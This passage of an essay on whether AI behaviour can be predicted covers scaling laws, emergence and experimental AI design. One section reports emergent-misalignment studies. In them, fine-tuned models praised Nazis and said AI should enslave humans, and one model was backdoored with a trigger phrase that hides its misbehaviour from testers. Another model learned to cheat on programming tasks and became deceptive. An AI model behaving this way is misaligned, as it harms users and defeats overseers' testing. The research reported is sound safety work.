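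At that point, the behaviour was complex in Loosemore's sense, even though the local rule fits on one line. The explanation came within about two years. Alex Damian and others found it by including a term that earlier analyses had left out, and a simple valley shows how it works. Let the sharpness S(y) vary with the position y along the valley floor, so that the loss is ½S(y)x². The slope along the valley is then

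½x²S′(y)

where S′(y) is the rate at which the sharpness changes. Because x is squared, a swing to either side pushes the network towards places where the valley is flatter. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the swings grow, the push gets stronger and the sharpness falls. The swings then shrink, and the sharpness can rise again.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a numerical theory. When several directions are unstable at once, the swings affect one another and are often chaotic, so the team gave up on predicting them individually. They averaged over them instead and obtained an equation for the smoothed path of the parameters θ. With a single unstable direction, it is

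dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They worked out σ² by noting that only one value keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

The equation, called a central flow, predicts the smoothed path, the size of the swings, and the smoothed loss, which is higher than the loss on the valley floor by σ²/η. For several kinds of network, these predictions closely matched training over thousands of steps. In one small image classifier, the equation correctly predicted the size of the swings in three directions at once, although the swings themselves looked erratic. The usual smooth approximation to gradient descent drifted away from the real path once training reached the edge.

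Experiments found the phenomenon before theory explained it, but the theory then made accurate numerical predictions for other networks. Cohen and colleagues did not derive in the general case that the sharpness stays near 2/η. They built this into the equation because they had observed it. No one has explained why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place. The derivation is informal, and the predictions become less accurate when the learning rate is very large. The predictions are for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small random batches.

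The central flow helps explain training, but it doesn't save computation either. Cohen and colleagues remark that ordinary gradient descent follows roughly the same path with less computation. The flow's equation shows, for example, that the learning rate has two separate effects. It sets the speed of training, and it keeps the network out of regions where the loss curves too sharply. The second effect may influence how well a network generalises, but Cohen and colleagues deliberately left generalisation aside, so their theory, like μP, is about optimisation.

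### Doubts about a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues answer several arguments against their project, including the argument that competent people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found it by now. They reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, that experimenters have much more to measure than before, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. The sceptics' argument is much like Loosemore's argument from fifty years of disappointing AI, and it is weak for the same reason.

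Sceptics also say that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model. The paper largely concedes this and expects a theory of whole language models to take a long time. The hope in the meantime is for "local theories" of separate pieces, such as the rules for scaling learning rates. These are useful to engineers, but Loosemore never denied that people could understand parts of an intelligent system. His argument was about what happens when the parts work together.

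Others think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, while Simon and colleagues want both. No learning method can do well on arbitrary data, so networks must succeed by exploiting patterns in natural data. This makes it very difficult to derive what a language model will do. The training rule is short, but the model's behaviour also depends on trillions of words of human writing, and nobody has a compact mathematical description of those.

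A newer concern is that AI will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the problem, and expected breakthroughs to come from scientists working with it. Seven months later, AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which makes their prediction look less certain. It hardly matters to the dispute with Loosemore who finds a derivation, as long as designers can use it.

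Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about how widely current theory applies. He observes that deep learning researchers rarely start with a prediction and test it, and usually start with something that works and explore from there. The regularities they find tend to hold only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which explains both why objects fall on Earth and why the Moon stays in orbit. The history of μP fits this description, since each new architecture or training schedule has required new rules or new tests.

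The most important objection for AI design is that people care about what a model can do and what it is trying to do, and equations about parameters are too fine-grained to show this. Simon and colleagues accept that these are different levels of study. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. Researchers who look inside language models already talk about features, such as the one for Texas, but the paper lists a precise definition of "feature" as an open problem for theorists.

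## Predicting what language models will do

Before paying for an expensive training run, developers try to predict its results without a theory of training. They train a series of small models, plot how some measurement changes with size, and extend the curve to the model they plan to build. This works if the larger model follows the same pattern as the smaller ones, whether or not anyone knows why the pattern exists.

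### Curves with a floor

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of finished training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and by too little data. Measuring loss in nats per token, Hoffmann's team fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

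The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. It gives a loss of 1.81 for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would need about 100 times the computation.

The reliability of such an extrapolation depends on the fit. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and others recovered much of the data from the published charts, refitted the formula, and got a floor of about 1.82. Their predicted loss differs from the original by 0.04 for Chinchilla and 0.07 for the model ten times as large.

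Nobody calculated the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 from gradient descent and the statistics of written language. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, mention one partial explanation, which traces scaling laws to the way models pack many features into a limited list of numbers. But researchers still have to measure the exponents for a new kind of data or network by training some models.

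OpenAI put the method to its most famous test with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its technical report used a simpler formula,

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where C is the total computation used in training. The company fitted the constants to runs with up to 10,000 times less computation. It made its forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and predicted the final loss on its own unpublished code very accurately.

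It also forecast a coding score, which is closer to what users care about. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that, over a group of problems,

average of −ln(pass rate) = gC^(−k)

where g and k are fitted constants, and it extrapolated this curve from runs with at most 1,000 times less computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the curve for one group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI wrote that four of the others came out almost as well, while GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest.

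Another trend reversed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when the outcome suggests the wrong answer, as when someone turns down a terrible bet that would have won. Several earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

The successful forecasts were made in advance and took far less computation than the run they predicted, so on computation alone they pass the shortcut test. They still rely on regularities fitted to small systems, which somebody had to build, and extended to a larger system of the same kind. Such regularities aren't a problem for Loosemore's argument, but they show that a designer can sometimes know an important fact about a machine in advance without deriving it, provided that a family of smaller machines can be built and measured with little computation.

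### Jumps, and how examiners mark them

In 2022 Jason Wei and others argued that some abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei's group catalogued 137 such abilities. For example, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

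Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the marking. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

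| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A language model can appear to gain an ability suddenly as it gets larger if its answers are marked all-or-nothing, even when the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. When Schaeffer's team rescored arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps largely disappeared. They also chose a metric harsh enough to make ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

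This shows that a smooth trend often underlies a jump, and a forecaster can try to extrapolate that trend instead. But a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and people who use the model will judge it by the harsh metric. Converting the forecast back to that metric magnifies any error in it. Suppose an answer needs 100 tokens and a forecaster expects the model to get each one right with probability 0.99, give or take 0.005. The share of perfect answers could then be anything from 22% to 61%.

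A score of zero may also mean that the test is too coarse to detect rare successes. If a small model solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, giving it one attempt at each of 100 problems will almost always produce a score of zero. In 2023 Shengding Hu and others let small models keep trying until they succeeded, so that even very low success rates could be measured and plotted. They then predicted the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%.

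Averages can hide progress too. In one explanation that Berti and colleagues survey, accuracy on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions for a while. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on the easy half of a test and falls from 20% to 10% on the hard half, the overall score stays at 40%. When accuracy on the hard half starts to rise as well, the overall score seems to rise suddenly.

Some sudden jumps in ability remain even with better metrics. Zhengxiao Du and others reported in 2024 that, on several tests, models of any size did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2, and that smoother metrics didn't change this. Other researchers have trained the same small network many times from different random starts. According to Berti and colleagues, the runs can split into two groups, one that acquires the ability and one that doesn't, and increasing the network's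 size changes the odds of acquiring it. A forecaster could learn those odds from many cheap runs and still be unable to predict the result of a single expensive one.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the argument over metrics misses the point. In his view, which is close to Loosemore's, neural networks are nonlinear systems whose overall behaviour people cannot derive from the activity of single neurons, and predicting when an ability will appear is practically impossible. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all of them again.

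Sensitivity to starting conditions makes it impossible to predict every final weight from an approximate description of those conditions. It matters much less for predicting overall accuracy, which is usually similar across networks that start from different random weights. OpenAI could not have forecast GPT-4's individual parameters, but predicting the model's overall performance did not require that.

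### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues object to how both sides use the word "emergence". (Melanie Mitchell, the third author, led the 1993 test of the edge of chaos.) In their view, emergence requires a system to reorganise so that people can describe and predict it through a coarse-graining, as engineers do with the flow of a fluid. A sudden jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

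They list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

- Adding more parts produces an organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system undergoes a rapid change, like a phase transition, that calls for a new description.
- The system itself uses compressed representations to work better.
- It finds new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

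On this view, emergence makes prediction easier, the opposite of what Wei's definition implies. For example, a few rotations describe what hundreds of units do in the network that learned clock addition. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard, asking whether a simple internal mechanism accompanies an ability, whether altering the mechanism alters the behaviour, and whether people can then ignore the individual weights. They say that researchers have yet to test most of Wei's 137 abilities in this way.

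Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergent order. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, many simple, nearly identical parts produce rich behaviour by following simple rules. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, get much of their structure from a complex environment, which adjusts each part individually.

The distinction matters for Loosemore's argument because his main example, the Game of Life, is a knowledge-out system. Anyone who knows Conway's rule and the starting pattern has all the relevant information and only has to work out what follows. A language model also depends on its training text, so knowing how gradient descent works is not enough to predict what it will do. Someone who fails to foresee that a model can draft a lease may simply know too little about the leases in that text. Complex interactions between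 the model's parts are a separate obstacle, and poor forecasts alone don't show which of the two caused them.

Krakauer and colleagues are more sceptical about intelligence, which they associate with doing "more with less". A calculator has many capabilities but can't turn one into another by analogy, and in September 2025 they saw little reason to expect more of language models. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that AI has produced since, including the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. They could still reply that we can't tell from a proof whether the system that produced it used a few general ideas or an enormous number of special ones.

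### From small models to test scores

Forecasters usually predict test scores in two steps. They first extrapolate how a smooth quantity, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, changes with computation. They then convert that quantity into accuracy, using the relationship between the two in existing models. Meta did this for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. It extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of computation and slightly underestimated the model's score on a set of school science questions.

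Errors in the first step feed into the second. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes going straight from training budget to accuracy. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, it fits a power law much like OpenAI's:

−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

Suppose a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in computation halves the negative logarithm of its score. The formula then predicts a score of 71% after the first increase and 84% after the second. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the direct method extrapolated better than the two-step method.

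The prompt also affects scores. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore forecasts them from both training computation and the amount of relevant material in the prompt. The benefit of extra material levels off, and scores fall when the prompt exceeds the length that a model can handle. The formula also worked for models that were not used to fit it, across three orders of magnitude of training computation.

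But when Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on such forecasts in 2025, they found smooth, predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the rest, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or failed to follow a trend. Apparently harmless choices, such as which text to use when measuring the loss, could make a predictable task unpredictable. A developer who picks a benchmark that scales smoothly can therefore forecast performance on it well, but that success is weak evidence that tasks nobody has plotted are also predictable.

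Some forecasters extend trends across the whole industry instead of extrapolating from small models. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and then used that rating to predict scores on tests of AI agents. In February 2025, the paper forecast that the best agents would fix 87% of the software bugs in a standard test set by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fixed about 81%. The forecast was fairly close, but forecasts from release dates depend on how fast companies will spend and invent, which no property of neural networks determines.

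### The loss curve of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of the company's code, which it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that developers should compare how well their models predict it.

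The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If the probabilities for two tokens were 0.5 and 0.2, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast after February 2026, at about 0.156 a year. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

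Under a standard scaling law, if computation grows by the same factor every year, improvements get smaller, because the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each year. If the loss starts 0.5 above the floor and a fifth of the gap closes each year, the loss would fall by 0.10, then 0.08, then 0.064. A sharp bend in this trend means that something outside the formula changed, such as the training method or the rate of spending.

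In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research while increasing the computation again. If so, the bend reflects OpenAI's circumstances more than a new fact about networks. The bend could also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a worry that the figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The estimate of a sevenfold change is also uncertain. METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

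Even a perfect forecast of this curve would have missed much of what happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

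| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Before that training, they were slightly worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting text, but afterward they outscored it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a lower limit on what a model can do, but he still considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

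The arrival of reasoning models changed the industry's trend too. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Anyone extending the older trend would have predicted less than half of the progress that followed.

The mismatch reversed in 2026. Loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break in trend. To explain this, three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that OpenAI's models have improved sometimes mainly in that respect and sometimes mainly in raw prediction.

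Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to Pachocki's chart, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is too sweeping for narrow tests, given OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval, but fair for broad abilities. In 2005 Yudkowsky had asked Loosemore for a predictive equation about minds. There are now several good ones, but they are best at predicting loss, which matters only because lower loss usually comes with greater ability.

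### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Forecasting scores also requires knowing what to measure. In February 2025 Jan Betley and others reported a change that nobody had thought to measure. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained no other bad behaviour.

The team then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. Another model graded the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful or anti-human attitudes, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions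 that the team had fixed in advance. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so extra training on code was not responsible.
- Training on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user in the examples asked for the flaws for a class on computer security. The model was therefore responding to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.
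- When the training examples contained insecure code only if a certain trigger phrase was present, the model misbehaved only when it saw the phrase. Anyone testing it without the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

The team had found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with plausible invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Nazis and the general hostility to humans. Asking before publication gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when almost everything seems obvious, but the survey still measured only surprise, not whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

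Within months, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice or reckless financial tips, and found that a single direction in a model's internal numbers accounted for much of it. Removing the direction found in one misaligned model also reduced misbehaviour in models trained on different bad advice. Models apparently learn to misbehave generally because that is simpler than learning the narrow habit. The researchers could force a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but that required larger changes to its parameters, and the model drifted back to general misbehaviour when they stopped forcing it.

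Researchers at OpenAI found a similar internal feature that was most active on text in the voices of morally dubious characters. Turning the feature up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

As with attention sinks, an apparently local change had a global effect that experts did not foresee, which Loosemore would have expected, and a coarse description then made sense of it. The description also has some predictive use. If the effect depends on the kind of character that the training examples imply, then changing the implication should change the effect. Anthropic tried this in November 2025 with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become deceptive in other ways as a result. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating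 was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

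## Building AI by experiment

Developers can forecast a large model's loss because they have already built and measured small ones. Loosemore had been urging AI researchers since 2005 to run much more ambitious experiments, building many complete artificial minds with different local rules to find out which ones worked.

### Theoretical psychology

Loosemore insisted on complete systems because he did not trust tests of separate parts. He wrote that designers may think they know what a mechanism will do, but they can't be certain until they have a full version that "grows up whilst interacting with a real environment".

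In October 2005 Loosemore proposed software that would make such tests quick. In a week, someone who was not an expert programmer could use it to produce 100 different cognitive systems, feed them all the same data, and compare their behaviour and inner workings. The next week, the researcher would start on another 100. People could also build logic-based systems with it, though he expected them to be embarrassed when they had to show how those systems dealt with real senses and movement.

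He also wanted to experiment with motivation. Each system would have motivations and emotions separate from its immediate goals. Researchers would put small systems with different motivations into simple virtual worlds and watch whether they stayed stable, cooperated and coped with threats.

By 2007 he was calling the programme theoretical psychology. Researchers would start with a design close to the human mind, as he recommended in his 2008 post, then systematically vary the local rules and record how the whole system performed. In 2013 he extended the idea to the study of people. He feared that if psychologists found the best model of each mental ability separately, the models would never combine into one theory. So he wanted software that could generate large families of models, which researchers would adjust until the models of different abilities fitted together.

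Loosemore said that the few earlier attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results. He probably meant the work of the connectionists of the early 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units. His 2013 version builds on a generalised form of connectionism and cites James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading.

That model has units for the strokes of letters, for letters and for four-letter words. Compatible units excite each other and conflicting ones inhibit each other. McClelland and Rumelhart wanted to explain why people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately when it is part of a word. In the model, the letters activate the word, which then supports its letters. People also do better with letters in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE, and so does the model, although it has no rules of pronunciation. MAVE partly activates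 HAVE, GAVE and SAVE, which support the letters they share with it.

McClelland and Rumelhart's model is a good example of simple local rules producing a result that few people would have guessed. But they were modelling one narrow ability and had detailed measurements of human readers for the model to match, so their success does not show that varying the parts of a whole mind would bring results as quickly.

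### Wilson's reply

Michael Wilson replied to the proposal on SL4 the same month, writing that people had been experimenting with a "stew of local dynamics" for at least two decades. His examples included John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules compete to control behaviour and a process like evolution replaces the weak ones. He also cited DUAL, Boicho Kokinov's design for a mind made of many small interacting agents.

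Loosemore challenged Wilson to name anyone who had systematically varied the local mechanisms of a *complete* general intelligence. Wilson replied that nobody had ever built one, so nobody could have done this. Loosemore's programme was therefore new, but only because it required a complete system to start from, which no one knew how to build.

Wilson cited Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, as an example of trial and error on a large scale. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could modify those rules. Lenat tried hundreds of handwritten rules and repeatedly changed the program's structure, while Eurisko explored smaller variations by itself. Wilson said researchers usually resort to this kind of trial and error when a system disappoints them.

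Eurisko became famous for designing fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. However, Lenat selected and guided its results, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. According to the LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO* (2009), nobody was known to have reproduced his results or seriously tried. Eurisko is therefore poor evidence for either side about what trial and error can achieve.

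Wilson's best objection was about where the designs would come from. Testing 100 systems in a 40-hour week leaves 24 minutes for each. No one can invent a new kind of mind in that time, so the 100 designs would have to be either very simple or very similar. Simple designs would allow only a crude search, and similar ones would cover a tiny part of an enormous range. Wilson allowed that the plan might work if intelligence came in modules and researchers only had to find the right way to connect them. But someone would first have to invent the modules, which is the hard part.

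Wilson was less critical of the experiments on motivation, which he said did not seem unreasonable in themselves and resembled something Goertzel had long favoured. But he objected that they were very unsafe. He argued that nobody can find a stable, friendly set of motives by trial and error, and that attempting it "will probably get everyone killed". Small programs in a virtual world could hardly kill everyone, but Wilson also worried that researchers would generalise from them to a powerful machine, where they might not survive their first serious mistake.

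### Robots without a plan

Before Loosemore, Rodney Brooks had rejected top-down design in favour of building complete systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1980s. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build an internal model of the room, worked out a plan from the model and then carried it out. They were slow, and the plan could fail if someone moved a chair.

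Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. In his first robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, and he got it working before adding anything else. A second layer picked a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and headed for them. Higher layers could influence lower ones, but none contained a map of the room or a description of what the robot as a whole was supposed to do. If someone moved a chair, the robot's sensors detected it and the lowest layer steered round it.

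The idea was not popular at first. When Brooks submitted his memo *Achieving Artificial Intelligence through Building Robots* to a conference, one reviewer called it "an extended, wandering complaint" with no scientific content. He first raised the possibility of robot vacuum cleaners in the same memo. He later co-founded iRobot, which released the Roomba in 2002 and sold millions of them.

Brooks and Loosemore agreed that a designer has to test a whole system in the real world. Brooks, however, began with the abilities of insects, and he could build and debug a robot one layer at a time because every stage already did something useful. Loosemore's story of the vital 1% implies that it may be impossible to build a mind this way. Nobody has built up from insect-like robots to human intelligence, so we don't yet know which of them was right about this method. Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks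 and his group began in 1993, was still far from human intelligence when work on it ended about ten years later.

### Sutton's lesson

The methods that led to today's AI are closer to those Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He named two such methods, search and learning.

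In his examples, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress slows, and a simpler method that uses far more computing power does better. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching an enormous number of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that learned from playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

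Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", a view close to Loosemore's. But he drew the opposite conclusion about copying people. He thought designers should build in only methods that can find and capture this complexity, not what people have discovered about their own thinking.

Sutton's history is selective, because he chose cases that fit his lesson. The later system AlphaFold 2 has a good deal of knowledge about proteins and geometry built in. Brooks published a reply within days, arguing that people were still applying their ingenuity, but to other parts of the work. For example, they had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so that the networks did not have to learn this separately for each position. The two accounts are compatible if what matters is how well the built-in knowledge works with more data and computation.

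Language models fit Sutton's lesson well. Their designers chose a simple training rule, a general network and a huge amount of text, and settled many of the details by experiment. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, by Ashish Vaswani and others at Google, is typical. The team tested different numbers of attention heads on a translation task instead of deriving the best number from a theory of language. A model with one head scored 0.9 points below the best setting, and too many heads also made the translations worse.

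In 2020 Noam Shazeer tested several ways of adding gates to the transformer layers that process each token separately. Some improved the results. Shazeer offered no explanation for their success and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Gates of this kind are now common in language models.

Loosemore was therefore right that researchers would find good designs by trial rather than proof. Theory did help in places, such as μP's rules for scaling learning rates, but nobody proved in advance that a language model could write a working program.

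He was wrong to expect that researchers would have to stay close to human cognition. Transformers are partly inspired by a very simplified picture of neurons, but they process thousands of tokens at once and learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still depend on people, because nearly all of their early training text was human writing. Developers used gradient descent to find a mechanism that could produce similar text.

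The search was also organised differently from the one he planned. Researchers mostly made small changes to a shared design, while gradient descent adjusted billions of parameters inside each version. This avoids Wilson's objection about the 24 minutes, because people did not have to invent most of what makes a trained model useful.

### Performance before understanding

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour in AI. Conceptual rigour means using clear terms, epistemic rigour means establishing reliable knowledge, and operational rigour means making sure systems perform well in practice. Logic-based AI was strong in epistemic rigour, because people could trace each step of a program's reasoning, but its programs failed outside narrow settings. In deep learning, operational rigour has largely replaced understanding.

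Nguyen's explanation is that AI developers can measure and improve their systems unusually quickly. They can change a model, test it on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and keep the change if the score rises. Medical researchers cannot try thousands of drug variants on patients this way. Developers can even train a system directly on the measure by which people will judge it. Scores can therefore rise quickly even if nobody knows why a change worked.

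The same loop makes it easy to fool oneself. Nguyen separates two meanings of "reproducible". The first is that repeating the same method gives similar numbers. A result can meet that standard and still fail the second, which is that the conclusion holds when conditions such as the data or settings change.

Unequal tuning is a common reason for this. Researchers who invent a method spend time finding its best settings, and may compare it with an older method they have hardly tuned. In 2017 Gábor Melis and others used automatic tuning to compare several language-modelling networks more fairly, and a standard design from the 1990s beat the more recent ones that were supposed to have replaced it. That same year, Mario Lucic and others found that most variants in a family of image generators reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts.

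Luck can mislead experimenters. Peter Henderson and others trained the same reinforcement-learning program ten times, changing only the random numbers it used. They divided the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' averages were so different that they looked like results from different methods.

The danger of mistaking luck for improvement grows with the number of designs. Suppose that Loosemore's weekly 100 systems are all equally good, and that luck changes each score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 100 will score about 2.5 points above the average, and a researcher who tests each system once will think it is a real improvement. To check, the researcher could train the ten best designs ten more times each. Luck then changes each design's new average by only about 0.3 points, so the ten designs will score close to the average of the rest. This doubles the number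 of runs, which is affordable for small models but not for one that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### Most improvements disappear

In a 2021 study, "Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?", Sharan Narang and others at Google tested how much of the published progress on transformers was real. They collected dozens of changes that other researchers had proposed, including new ways to normalise numbers, share parameters and compute attention. They implemented all the changes in the same code and gave each model about the same number of parameters or amount of computation. They also trained the unmodified transformer several times to measure how much its results varied by chance.

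Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Many of those that did help were minor or had been developed in the same code that Narang's team used. Shazeer's gates helped, as did some designs that simply had more parameters or used more computation.

The team did not retune the settings for each change because they thought a useful change should work without retuning. This may have been unfair to some changes. But developers who adopt a published idea often don't retune either, and an improvement that needs the inventor's own code and settings is of little use to them.

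This result is a problem for the view that experiment is a straightforward alternative to theory, because each of these changes had come with experimental evidence in its favour. It also counts slightly against Loosemore's story of the vital 1%, because it suggests that a transformer's overall performance is not very sensitive to many details of its local rules. If so, experimenters waste effort on changes that do nothing, but they are less likely to miss the only design that works.

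### When the small test picks the wrong design

Even a real improvement in a small model can disappear in a large one. Suppose that the loss above the floor is 10/C^0.10 for design A and 14/C^0.12 for design B, where C is the amount of computation in some convenient unit:

| Computation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| 10⁷ | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A researcher who can run only the smallest test would choose A, which is the wrong design for the largest model. Testing at several sizes helps, because it can show that B improves faster, but noise can easily hide the difference between two such similar exponents. Yi Tay and others compared ten kinds of network in 2022 and found that the best one changed with scale. This is a serious problem for Loosemore's programme, which relied on small, quick systems to identify which mechanisms a full intelligence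 would need.

The tests can also be at fault. Nguyen argues that a benchmark can be trusted only if the model did not see the questions during training and has learned what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The first condition is hard to guarantee when the training data includes much of the public internet. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and others at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular benchmark. The strongest models did about as well on both sets, but some others did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones.

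Image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass behind them fail the second condition. They do well on ordinary photographs but often miss a cow on a beach. New photographs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because most of those cows would be standing on grass too.

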